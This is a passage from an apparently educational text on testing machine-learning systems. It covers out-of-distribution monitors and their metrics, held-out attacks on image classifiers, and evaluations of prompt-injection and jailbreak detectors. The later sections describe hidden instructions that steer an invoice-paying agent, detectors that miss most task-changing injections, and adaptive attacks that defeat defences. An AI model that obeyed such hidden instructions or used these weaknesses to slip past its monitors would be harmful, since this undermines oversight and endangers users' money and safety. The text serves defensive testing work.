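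A valid picture may no longer match its original label. All the digits and house numbers started as a 5, and the generators counted any other answer as an error. But if the changes turned the 5 into a 1, a model that answers "1" is correct. On average, people still saw a 5 in only 38% of the valid house numbers. For Sinvad the figure was 9%, although its pictures looked like real house numbers. People confirmed only about six of the 100 failures it reported on house numbers.

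These generators are old, and the study used only one starting label per task, so its percentages are weak evidence about current tools. Newer image models produce much more convincing pictures, but Sinvad's images of house numbers show that a convincing picture can still have the wrong label. *DiffGAN* (2024) needs no labels because it generates pictures for differential testing, but someone still has to check that each picture shows something the models should recognize.

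Testers can have a language model write test questions in the same way, with the same risk. Asked to reword "Which visits may a patient skip?", it might produce "Which visits must a patient attend?", which looks similar but has the opposite answer. If the reference answer isn't updated to match, the test can pass a wrong response or fail a correct one. Testers should therefore have people read a random sample of both passes and failures before reporting a failure rate on generated questions.

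## How is behaviour on inputs unlike the training data tested?

A product in use will receive inputs unlike any that its developers collected. The learned component may still handle them correctly. If it does not, the product should detect this and switch to its fallback before anyone is harmed. Testers have to check for both outcomes, and which one counts as a pass depends on why the input is unfamiliar.

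### Kinds of unfamiliar input

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) separate three cases in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a review from the University of York. Their example is the traffic-sign detector in a car built for the European market.

| Where the input lies | Example | Source of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the operational design domain | A Chinese traffic sign | Nobody designed the car for it |
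| Inside the domain, but missed by the data | A rare European sign that appears in only a few training pictures | Data collection |
| Inside the domain and covered by the data, but not learned | A sign the network fails to recognize because developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score | Training |

The car should stop relying on the detector when it encounters a Chinese sign. The specification requires the car to read a rare European sign correctly, so a fallback is only second best in that case. A European sign that the network failed to learn still looks like the training data, so a monitor that rejects unfamiliar pictures cannot be expected to reject it.

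Researchers also classify unfamiliar inputs by what has changed. In a *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same. For example, developers train a detector on daytime pictures, but customers use it when driving at night. Hodge and colleagues also mention blurred cameras, software that reads Fahrenheit as Celsius, and a car designed for US roads and imported to Britain. The model may still be right after such a shift, so a tester can require correct outputs.

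A *new class* is something for which the model has no label. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes a network trained to label street scenes on pictures that had no category for dogs. When a dog crosses the road, every label the network can give it is wrong, so the product can pass the test only by rejecting the output or handling the situation in some other way.

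Some cases fall in between, such as an overturned truck, or people in winter coats when the detector was trained on pictures taken in summer. Ferreira and colleagues call these semantic shifts, but other researchers use that term for new classes, so a test report should describe the condition itself.

In a *concept shift*, the inputs stay the same but the right answer changes, for instance because a new law gives an old road sign a different meaning. No monitor can detect this from the images, and tests that use the old labels will miss it, so someone has to check whether the labels are still right.

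### How a monitor scores unfamiliarity

Most runtime monitors for unfamiliar inputs calculate a score for each input and reject it if the score is above a threshold. The simplest score uses the model's output confidence:

score = 1 − highest probability the model gives to any label

If a sign detector gives probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 to three signs, the score is 0.03. If it gives 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the score is 0.60.

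Other monitors measure distance in feature space. The monitor stores the average of the features that the network computes for the training pictures in each class, and measures how far the new picture lies from the average of the class that the model chose. With *n* features *u* and class averages *c*, one version is

distance = √(((u₁ − c₁)² + … + (uₙ − cₙ)²) / n)

SMIRK's monitor uses a third kind of score, reconstruction error. Some monitors check simple properties of the image, such as its brightness, without using the model.

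Whichever score a monitor uses, the choice of threshold is a trade-off between missed unfamiliar inputs and false alarms. Suppose a monitor scores five familiar pictures 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, and four unfamiliar ones 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9.

| Reject scores above | Unfamiliar pictures rejected | Familiar pictures rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.45 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 5 |

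Developers often set a monitor's alarm threshold to give an acceptable false-alarm rate on data they already have. *EvoEye* (2026), a comparison of monitors for Baidu's Apollo driving system, uses target rates of 1% and 5%. The actual rate may differ when conditions change. *SAFECAST* (2026) reports that failure detectors for robots can warn late or not at all if developers calibrate them only on familiar conditions.

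### The usual measures

The *true-positive rate* is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the monitor rejects, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of familiar inputs that it rejects. Plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve, or *AUROC*, equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input has a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting as half. The nine pictures above form 20 such pairs, and the unfamiliar picture has the higher score in 18, so the AUROC is 0.9. A monitor that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

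Another common measure is the false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 95%, but researchers calculate it in two ways. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) sets the threshold so that the monitor catches 95% of the anomalies, and counts the normal inputs it rejects. Other researchers set it so that the monitor accepts 95% of the familiar inputs, and count the unfamiliar ones it also accepts. The same monitor can get very different figures under the two definitions.

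*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither confidence nor feature distance measures unfamiliarity. Confidence reflects how sure the model is when choosing among its own labels. A classifier for cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one of them, and may be unsure about an ordinary photograph that shows both. Feature distance fails when the model has had no reason to learn the features that distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. The researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped with the cats', and the distance score had an AUROC of only 0.537.

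They found similar problems with text. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another was right 96% of the time on familiar data. Monitors based on its confidence, with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, also accepted more than 92% of the inputs from each of two other data sets. One of these sets poses the same task, so the model may have judged many of its sentences correctly, but the acceptance rate does not show whether it did.

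Results also vary by field. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on models that predict the properties of materials. Across 264 settings, every detector that had not learned from labelled examples of unfamiliar inputs had a median AUROC within 0.01 of 0.5, the score expected from guessing.

### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a product uses only one. A black-box tester usually sees only whether the product accepts or rejects each input, which gives a single point on the ROC curve. AUROC also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. One monitor might give every familiar input 0.1 and every unfamiliar one 0.9, while another gives them 0.500 and 0.501. Both have a perfect AUROC, but a slight change in the camera could make the second monitor useless. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) therefore proposes a measure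 that accounts for the separation between scores.

The rarity of unfamiliar inputs doesn't affect AUROC, although it largely determines what share of alarms are false. *What Information Matters?* (2026) recommends the area under the precision-recall curve when such inputs are rare, because precision falls when false alarms outnumber real ones. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) gives an extreme example from surveillance video. Thresholds that caught 90% of the abnormal frames produced a median of about 31,900 false alarms an hour, out of 36,000 frames at ten frames a second.

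For a moving machine, the warning also has to come in time. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) groups the frames of recorded drives into episodes and counts false alarms per minute. It tested monitors on four driving planners. At one false alarm every two minutes, one of its better monitors detected between 34% and 54% of the episodes in which a planned path led to a collision. At one false alarm every 30 seconds, it detected between 71% and 84%. Both rates are too high for a driver to tolerate. The recordings total 50 minutes, which is too short to measure a more realistic rate, such as one false alarm an hour.

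*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines precision, recall and detection time in one measure for robots. This makes monitors easier to rank, but a tester with a fixed time limit still needs to know how many warnings came before that limit.

### Unfamiliar inputs or wrong outputs?

Researchers disagree about what a monitor should detect. In most studies, it should detect out-of-distribution inputs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, say that it should detect the model's errors. They define the scope of a model *f* as the set of inputs on which it is right:

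scope of f = {x : f(x) = correct answer for x}

An input outside this set is *out of model scope*, however ordinary it looks. The set depends on the model, so retraining changes it.

One of their arguments is that nobody can say exactly where the training distribution ends. They brightened the pictures in a standard test set in steps, and the network's accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80%, 55% and then 38%. Any cutoff for calling the pictures out-of-distribution would be arbitrary, but each output is still either right or wrong.

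To measure how much the choice of target matters, the researchers paired each of three collections of small pictures with nine sets of unfamiliar ones. Three of the nine sets contained new classes, three contained pictures that the researchers had brightened, blurred or pixelated, and three contained deliberate attacks. They ran the resulting 27 data sets on two networks.

They then simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector by rejecting exactly the pictures they knew came from the unfamiliar sets. With new classes, this detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, all of them on familiar pictures. It missed a larger share with altered pictures and attacks, and it also rejected many pictures that the network had classified correctly.

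The 7% figure depends on how many of the inputs show new classes. Suppose a network is wrong on every picture of a new class and on 6.3% of familiar pictures, as theirs was on the originals in the brightness test. If half of 10,000 pictures show new classes, a perfect detector of new classes catches 5,000 errors and misses 315, or 6%. If only 1% show new classes, it catches 100 and misses 624, or 86%. New classes are usually rare in use, so the experiment probably understates the share of errors that a detector would miss.

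Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors in all 54 combinations of data set and network. The monitors ranked differently at detecting out-of-distribution inputs than at detecting the network's errors, so a maker who chooses a monitor by its out-of-distribution results may not get the one that catches the most errors. Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues had earlier recorded both kinds of detection for three monitors on 79 data sets, in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (2021), and found the monitors no more accurate than a random one.

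Hodge and colleagues point out that safety claims hold only inside the specified domain, which is the main argument for continuing to look for unfamiliar inputs. If the European car happens to read three Chinese signs correctly, its maker still has no evidence about the fourth. A monitor that lets the car continue because the model was right leaves it in conditions that no safety case covers. Looking for errors also requires correct answers. Testers have these in the laboratory, but *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, reports that they are often unavailable in use. Operators therefore watch for changes in the data instead.

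The argument about safety claims supports checking inputs against the operational design domain more than against the training distribution, which can be quite different. The maker has promised correct behaviour inside the domain, so it is reasonable to judge a monitor there by the errors it catches. For inputs outside the domain, the maker has promised only that the product will stop relying on the model, so a correct output does not justify accepting the input.

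Recent work mostly tries to detect both unfamiliar inputs and likely errors. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) give each input one score for unfamiliarity and another for the likelihood of an error, each with its own threshold. They count an accepted output as right only if the input was familiar and the label correct. Adding a dedicated unfamiliarity score to the model's confidence helped considerably with inputs very unlike the training data, but only a little with those that resembled it.

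On familiar data, a dedicated score such as feature distance can be worse than confidence at identifying a classifier's errors. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tested a classifier that was wrong on 7.1% of its test pictures. Confidence distinguished errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.82 for feature distance. The study then used 1,000 labelled pictures to choose a threshold that would keep the error rate among accepted pictures below 5%, with 95% statistical confidence. With a score closely related to confidence, this threshold accepted 85% of the test pictures, and the classifier was wrong on 2.1% of those. The study trained only one network, and the error-rate guarantee does not apply once conditions change.

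*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) uses "out of model scope" in another sense, for an input in which the network has not found the features it relies on, such as the edges of a runway. The paper's monitor reads the network's internal activity and had an AUROC of 0.96 at telling pictures of a runway from pictures cropped so that all four runway corners were missing. This result does not show whether the monitor would detect that the network had put a visible runway in the wrong place.

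### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, combined three monitors around a network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing:

- The domain monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angles are within the specified limits for an approach.
- The distribution monitor rejects a picture if its brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied its pixel values are) or amount of edges is extreme compared with the training pictures.
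- The model-scope monitor compares the network's internal values with those recorded when it was right.

In the study, only 64% of the training pictures in the public data set were inside the domain, and the researchers removed the rest before training.

They scored the monitors with measures from *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022). In the landing study, each measure is a share of all pictures. *Safety gain* is the share where the network was wrong and the monitor rejected the output, *residual hazard* is the share where the network was wrong and the monitor accepted the output, and *availability cost* is the share where the network was right and the monitor rejected the output. The table gives the results for 2,212 simulated pictures of 79 runways. The last column is calculated from the others.

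| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| Domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Together, the monitors removed almost half of the errors, but they rejected 41% of the pictures to do so. The model was still wrong on 18% of the pictures they accepted, compared with 20% without any monitor. If pictures had been rejected at random, the model would have been wrong on 20% of the rejected ones. The domain and distribution monitors were barely better than that at finding errors, and only the model-scope monitor was clearly better.

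This comparison is somewhat unfair to the domain monitor. If the aircraft is too far to one side, the monitor should reject the picture whether or not the network finds the runway, but the study counts the rejection against the monitor whenever the network's output is correct. Scoring pictures inside and outside the domain separately would avoid this.

Dario and colleagues then altered the pictures without changing the recorded position of the aircraft, so the domain monitor had nothing new to detect. The next table shows three of the 15 alterations. Each figure is a share of all pictures.

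| Alteration | Network wrong | Distribution monitor: errors accepted | Distribution monitor: correct outputs rejected | Model-scope monitor: errors accepted | Model-scope monitor: correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight noise | 31.9% | 0% | 67.9% | 28.0% | 11.4% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 1.2% | 66.6% | 21.3% | 9.0% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

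The distribution monitor rejected almost every picture with slight noise, although the network was right on two thirds of them. On pictures with frosted blur, the network made nearly twice as many errors as on the originals, but the monitor accepted most of the blurred pictures. A tester who tried only noise and fog would have concluded that the monitor was very cautious but safe.

Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still reject too many correct outputs for use in safety-critical systems. They scored each picture separately and did not simulate abandoned landings, so the results do not show whether a rejection would have come early enough for the pilot to go around.

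### Withholding whole conditions from development

Only a test of the complete product can show whether it responds acceptably and in time. The procedure below uses a hypothetical car that reads speed-limit signs and limits its speed. As a fallback, the car uses the limit stored in its map and alerts the driver.

1. *Choose the conditions to withhold.* The testers list kinds of condition, pick several and keep every example of them away from the developers. Here they withhold all electronic signs and all signs partly covered by snow. As with SMIRK's pictures, a random split would leave near-copies in the training data. They also choose one condition outside the domain, signs in miles per hour.
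2. *Keep the monitor's developers away from them too.* Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues required that nobody use the test data to train the model or to build or validate the monitor. The same should apply to choosing the threshold.
3. *Fix the acceptable response and the time limit.* Within two seconds of passing a sign, the car must either apply the right limit or have switched to its fallback. With signs in miles per hour, only the fallback is acceptable.
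4. *Fix the pass marks.* The car may fail to respond acceptably in at most 2% of the runs in each condition. Needless fallbacks may make up at most 3% of runs with familiar signs and 20% with withheld ones. Hodge and colleagues similarly advise giving a detector measurable targets instead of asking for a "robust" one.
5. *Run the complete product.* The testers drive it past familiar and withheld signs in mixed order and time its responses.
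6. *Repeat the runs with the monitor off.* If the car then applies the right limit, the fallback in the original run was needless. Outside the domain, no fallback is needless.

The table shows made-up results for 200 runs in each condition. A fallback that came too late counts as a failure.

| Condition | Right limit applied | Needed fallback | Needless fallback | Failures (car too fast) | Verdict |
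|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar signs | 190 | 4 | 4 | 2 (0) | Pass |
| Signs partly covered by snow | 96 | 45 | 56 | 3 (1) | Fail: 28% needless fallbacks |
| Electronic signs | 141 | 12 | 3 | 44 (31) | Fail: 22% failures |
| Signs in miles per hour | 0 | 197 | – | 3 (0) | Pass |

The two failed conditions need different remedies. The monitor usually detects snow but responds too cautiously. It rarely detects when the car misreads an electronic sign, perhaps because such signs resemble the training data. The overall failure rate, 6.5% of 800 runs, does not show this difference.

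The testers also have to score how harmful each failure is, since driving too fast is usually more dangerous than driving too slowly. In the results above, the electronic signs account for 31 of the 32 runs in which the car drove too fast.

Some products need further measures, such as whether they complete their task. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) simulated a car that had to pass a series of checkpoints while its planner received faulty commands. It recorded whether the car completed its mission and how it recovered, as well as false rejections and the frequency of fallback. A car that stops at every doubtful sign would score well on harm but fail to complete its mission.

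The same procedure works for a product built on a language model. The testers of a clinical trial assistant could withhold every document in one format, such as scanned tables, and require the assistant either to give the right visit date or to refer the user to a person. But these documents are usually withheld only from the company's own development, and the supplier may have trained the model on millions of scanned tables. The same problem arises with images, since many developers, including Dario and colleagues, start with a network that someone else has trained. The test still shows how the product behaves with scanned tables, but it is weaker evidence of how the product handles inputs that are new to the model.

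An outside tester may be unable to do step 6, because many products do not let users switch off the monitor. The tester can still count the failures and fallbacks, but can't tell which fallbacks on withheld signs were unnecessary.

Once the developers have seen the results and adjusted the car, electronic signs are no longer a withheld condition. Testers can still use them to check the repair, but they need a different withheld condition for the next test of unfamiliar conditions.

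### Conditions nobody thought of

The testers withheld snow and electronic signs from the training data because they had thought of them. The car may also encounter a sign reflected in a shop window or printed on the back of a bus, and the testers could not have withheld these cases if they hadn't thought of them.

Success on one kind of unfamiliar input is also weak evidence that a system will handle another. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines and gave it a third label for everything else, with cups and skyscrapers as training examples. The network then assigned the third label to bottles and cans, but not reliably to hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines. They also found that the features best suited to detecting one set of unfamiliar pictures worsened detection of other sets.

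Repeating runs in the same conditions does not show how the car handles new conditions in general. A thousand runs in snow give a precise failure rate for snow, but snow is only one kind of condition. The tester has still tried only two conditions inside the domain, however many runs each one had.

Testers can make the sample less dependent on their own ideas by asking people outside the project to propose conditions and taking others from accident reports. They can then select the withheld conditions at random from the combined list, so that nobody favours the easy cases. This lets them draw conclusions about the whole list, including its untested conditions, but nothing definite about conditions missing from it.

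## How can a test cover attacks nobody has described yet?

Every test case needs a concrete input. A tester can drive a car through snow to see how it copes, but cannot send a product an attack that nobody has thought of. Unlike the weather, attackers can also adapt by watching what a product rejects and trying something else. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of online advertisers, who alter the pixels of their adverts to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of adverts.

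Testers can write requirements that don't depend on the attacker's technique, withhold some known attacks from the developers, and pay skilled people to invent new ones. These methods can't guarantee that a test covers every attack nobody has described yet.

### Requirements that name the outcome

A *prompt injection* is an instruction hidden in text that a language model is supposed to treat only as data, such as an email it has to summarize. If a requirement lists the known prompt injections a product must resist, it is out of date as soon as someone invents another. A more durable requirement names the outcome to prevent and includes a *threat model*, a description of the attacker's access, knowledge and budget. The table shows an invented example for an agent that pays a company's invoices.

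| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome to prevent | The agent sends money to an account that is not on the list of approved suppliers |
| Access | The attacker can email invoices to the company but cannot log in to its systems |
| Knowledge | The attacker knows which product the company uses, but not its prompt or settings |
| Feedback | The attacker sees whether the money arrives, usually within a day |
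| Budget | Two people working full time for two weeks (160 hours), plus €5,000 for software and computing |
| Not covered | Bribed employees and stolen passwords |

No row mentions an attack technique, so the tester can judge any attack by checking the bank records, even one invented during the test.

The entries also limit what the result means. A test based on this table doesn't cover attackers who can buy their own copy of the product, try thousands of invoices a day and see the results at once. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, states its limits explicitly. Its threat model counts an attack as successful if the detector classifies it as harmless, whatever the language model behind the detector then does. The attacker uses six fixed kinds of attack, gets no feedback and does not adapt, and every input is a single English message. A company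 that used these results would still have to find out whether a missed attack could move its money.

A requirement based on the outcome also allows a test that needs no attack. The tester uses fault injection to replace the model's output with an order to pay €4,000 to an unknown account, as if an attack had completely fooled the model. If ordinary code checks every payment against the supplier list, the payment should fail. This one test covers every attack that works by making the model order such a payment, including those nobody has described. It doesn't cover an attack that gets a new account onto the list.

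Many products can't have a control like this, because the harm is in the text itself. No simple program can decide whether a chatbot's answer would help someone commit a crime. Such products rely on learned components to recognize attacks or refuse dangerous requests, and testing those components requires actual attacks.

### Held-out attacks

A *held-out attack* is a type of attack that testers keep from the developers and out of the training data, and use only for testing. Testers withhold it as they would withhold snow or electronic signs, but they look for the most damaging version of each attack instead of a typical one. Kaufmann and colleagues found that their attacks reduced accuracy only moderately until they optimized the attacks against the model, which made accuracy fall sharply.

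Their benchmark, ImageNet-UA, dates from 2019, and the figures below come from a later revision. It contains 19 attacks on image classifiers, 18 of them new. Eight are for testing, and developers may use the other 11 to tune their defences. Each attack is a function *A* that alters a picture *x* according to a set of adjustable values δ:

altered picture = A(x, δ), where the size of δ is at most ε

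In the snow attack, δ sets the intensity of individual snowflakes, and the attack searches for the snowfall most likely to make the classifier wrong. The limit ε is meant to keep the picture recognizable, and the researchers checked this with human participants. A model's score is its average accuracy under the eight test attacks.

The usual attack in this field changes every pixel slightly, with a cap on the change to any one pixel. Another common attack caps the total change to the picture instead. The table shows three versions of the ResNet-50 network and two newer models. The last column shows accuracy under whichever of the eight attacks did the most damage.

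| Model | Unaltered pictures | Per-pixel attack | Eight held-out attacks, average | Eight held-out attacks, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, trained against the per-pixel attack | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50, trained against the total-change attack | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
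| DINOv2 | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.2% |

Training against the per-pixel attack raised accuracy under that attack from 0% to 38.9%, but accuracy under the held-out attacks rose only from 1.6% to 10.0%. A tester who reused the training attack would have reported almost four times the accuracy measured under the held-out attacks. This network also scores far higher than ConvNeXt-V2-large on the per-pixel test, even though ConvNeXt-V2-large's average accuracy under the held-out attacks is almost twice as high.

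The average depends heavily on the choice of attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend training against the total-change attack as the stronger baseline, partly because of its 13.9% average in the table. That advantage comes from one attack, which alters the picture in its compressed JPEG form. Against the JPEG attack, the network trained on the total-change attack scores 39.7% and the other specially trained network scores 6.9%. Without the JPEG attack, their averages are 10.2% and 10.4%, which puts the other network slightly ahead.

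An average also treats all eight attacks as equally likely, whereas a real attacker will use whichever works best. The network trained on the per-pixel attack is right on only 0.7% of pictures when an attacker overlays coloured polygons. A test report should therefore give the lowest result as well as the average.

These figures may be too pessimistic for a product whose internals are secret, because the attacks used full access to each model. Secrecy gives only partial protection, though, because the researchers also found that the attacks can transfer to models whose internals the attacker has not seen.

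### A formal definition and its limits

Researchers have used "unforeseen attack" in different senses. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) define it formally in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*. Training assumes an attacker who can change an input *x* into any input in a set S(x). The real attacker can change *x* into any input in a set T(x). The real attacker is unforeseen if, for almost every *x*, T(x) contains everything in S(x) and more.

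For example, suppose the developers train against changes of up to 4 brightness levels per pixel. An attacker who can make changes of up to 8 levels is unforeseen. An attacker who can only add snow does not count as unforeseen, because snowfall does not include all the small pixel changes used in training, but one who can add snow and also make those pixel changes does.

The *adversarial risk* L is the average loss when the attacker makes the worst available change to each input. The real attacker has every option that the developers assumed, so L under T is at least as large as L under S. Dai and colleagues derive a limit on the difference. They divide the network into a part *h* that computes features and a final part that classifies them, and define the *variation* V as

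V(h, T) = average over x of the largest ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖, with x₁ and x₂ both in T(x)

This is how far the attacker can move the features of a typical input. The bound is then

L under T − L under S ≤ ρ × σ × V(h, T)

Here σ limits how fast the classifier's output can change as the features change, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change with that output. With made-up values of ρ = 1, σ = 2 and V = 0.05, the unforeseen attacker can add at most 0.1 to the average loss. If V were 2 instead, the limit would be 4, which is useless if the loss only ranges from 0 to 1.

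The bound assumes that σ and ρ are finite and that the original inputs come from the same distribution in both cases. V is harder to handle because it depends on T, which the developers do not know. They can measure the variation under S, so Dai and colleagues introduce an *expansion function*, which limits how much larger the variation under T can be. Nobody can check that this limit holds for an attack nobody has described.

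The result is useful for training. When the researchers added a penalty for high variation, their models became more robust to several attacks not used in training. But the result doesn't give a tester a guarantee to cite, and a black-box tester can't measure the features.

### Withholding whole collections of text

Developers of text detectors usually get their examples from published collections, each with its own format and style. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 collections containing about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. The texts include prompt injections, harmful requests, *jailbreaks* (prompts meant to get a model to ignore its safety rules), ordinary questions and company emails. He trained simple classifiers to recognize malicious texts from a language model's internal activity and evaluated them in two ways.

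In ordinary *cross-validation*, the tester shuffles all the texts, divides them into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until every part has been used for testing. In *leave-one-dataset-out testing*, the tester trains on all the collections except one, tests on that one, and repeats this for each collection. Fomin merged two closely related collections for leave-one-dataset-out testing, which left 17.

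With the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 in leave-one-dataset-out testing. Given one malicious and one harmless text chosen at random, it ranked the harmless one as more suspicious 0.4% of the time in cross-validation and 8.8% of the time in leave-one-dataset-out testing. Across four language models, the AUROC was 8 to 16.5 percentage points lower in leave-one-dataset-out testing.

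The likely explanation is that the classifier learns to recognize which collection a text came from. This works because six of the collections contain only attacks and five contain only harmless texts. If every email in the training data is harmless, for example, the classifier can treat the email format as evidence of harmlessness. That helps in any test that draws on the same collections, but not against an attack written as an email. On one collection of harmless company emails, the share wrongly flagged as attacks was 0.8% when other emails from the collection were in the training data and 17.4% when none were.

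Fomin trained another classifier to identify which collection a text came from, and it was right up to 96.6% of the time. The detectors could therefore have used this shortcut, but the test doesn't measure how much they relied on it. When he removed 14 features that looked like shortcuts, the AUROC changed by only 0.1 percentage points because other features compensated. He does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Some of the gap may reflect kinds of attack that appear in only one collection. Combining the scores of 17 separately trained classifiers into one AUROC could also lower the result if their scales differ.

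Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one mixed collection, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another. Detection also varied with the language model. When Fomin withheld a collection of attacks on tool-using agents, the classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of them and the one built on the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B detected none.

Fomin's paper also reports that his classifier detects several kinds of attack better than released products do. He has an interest in that comparison because he works for Zenity, a security vendor. The gap between the two test methods is less suspect, since it makes his own classifiers look worse.

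His results also suggest that testers should withhold the source of an attack as well as its type, because a detector may recognize the format of withheld attacks that come from the same collection as some of its training texts. Even then, withholding one collection may understate the gap if the detector was trained on a similar collection made in the same way.

### False alarms on harmless text

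Any test with held-out attacks also needs harmless inputs that the developers have not seen, including some that resemble attacks, because a detector that rejects everything will catch every future attack. One released detector in Fomin's comparison came close, catching 99.8% of attacks but flagging 82.4% of harmless texts.

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, June 2026) tested three released prompt-injection detectors. It set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in a standard collection, then tested the detector on other kinds of text at the same threshold.

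| Kind of text | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt-Guard 2, larger | Prompt-Guard 2, smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts with words typical of attacks: flagged | 46% | 19% | 13% |
| Jailbreak prompts: missed | 14% | 1% | 8% |
| Documents with hidden instructions to add harmful content: missed | 65% | 22% | 90% |
| Documents with hidden instructions to change the task: missed | 69% | 69% | 97% |

A false-alarm rate of 1% on one collection rose to between 13% and 46% on another. ProtectAI v2 flagged 40% of harmless documents but only 31% of documents with hidden instructions to change the task, so it did worse than chance.

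Biswas emphasizes that when the detectors missed an attack, they were nearly certain it wasn't one, giving it an attack probability of 1% or less on average. This is largely because his thresholds were between 0.4% and 2.8%, and any missed attack must have scored below the threshold. A company still can't catch these attacks by sending uncertain cases to a person, because their scores are too low to seem uncertain.

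A missed attack does harm only if it works on the model behind the detector. Biswas sent the hidden instructions to two small language models with no other defence, and about 40% worked. With the larger Prompt-Guard in front of one of these models, 25% of the attacks both passed the detector and worked.

The September 2026 study by Shire and Kim concentrates on harmless text. Their best detector had an *F1 score* of 0.988 on withheld texts from the same sources as its training data. F1 combines precision and recall:

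F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The detector blocked only 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts, but 31% of 872 harmless prompts about security and related topics, taken from public collections, and 48% of 600 harmless prompts that the researchers had written to resemble attacks. A second reader labelled 200 of these prompts without seeing the first reader's labels, and the two agreed on whether the prompt was harmless in 199 cases.

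These are stress-test rates, and the share of harmless prompts blocked in use depends on what people ask. If 2% of a company's harmless prompts are like those in the public set, the detector would block about 0.02 × 31% + 0.98 × 1.2% ≈ 1.8% of its harmless traffic. At a security firm where 60% of harmless prompts are like those, it would block about 19%.

Changing the threshold did not solve the problem. The researchers tried the full range of thresholds for three detectors, and none gave an F1 of at least 0.95 while blocking 10% or less of the public prompts. They then trained detectors on additional harmless prompts that resembled attacks. This nearly eliminated false alarms on the prompts they had written, but most false alarms on the public prompts remained. As with the image attacks, training helped mainly with inputs similar to the training examples.

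### A held-out attack is still a known attack

None of these tests contains a truly new attack, because somebody had to describe each held-out attack before a tester could use it. The developers may have read about it, and the supplier of the underlying model may have trained on it. The available attacks are also a biased sample. For example, Kaufmann and colleagues included only attacks that a fast, gradient-based search can optimize, but real attackers have no reason to limit themselves to those.

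The objection is strong when a product passes but much weaker when it fails. Success against eight held-out attacks shows that a product's protection extends beyond the attacks used in training, but not how far. If a detector misses attacks that its developers could have looked up, there is little reason to expect it to stop unpublished ones. Most of the results above are failures of this kind.

Testers can partly meet the objection by separating attacks by date. Suppose a company keeps a copy of the version it released in January and tests it in July against attacks first published after the release. The result arrives six months late, and the company may have replaced that version by then, but the test measures how well the version handles attacks that nobody had publicly described when it was finished. The other methods can only estimate this. Biswas cites studies in which the miss rates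 of filters in use rose over several months as attacks evolved.

### Testers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks, held out or not, doesn't adapt to the product's responses. A skilled tester studies each response, works out which part of the product produced it and changes the next attempt. An automated search also uses earlier results, but only within the parameters someone set, while a person can switch to a different kind of attack. Fomin cites a 2025 study in which Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to get past twelve recent defences and argued that static tests overstate robustness.

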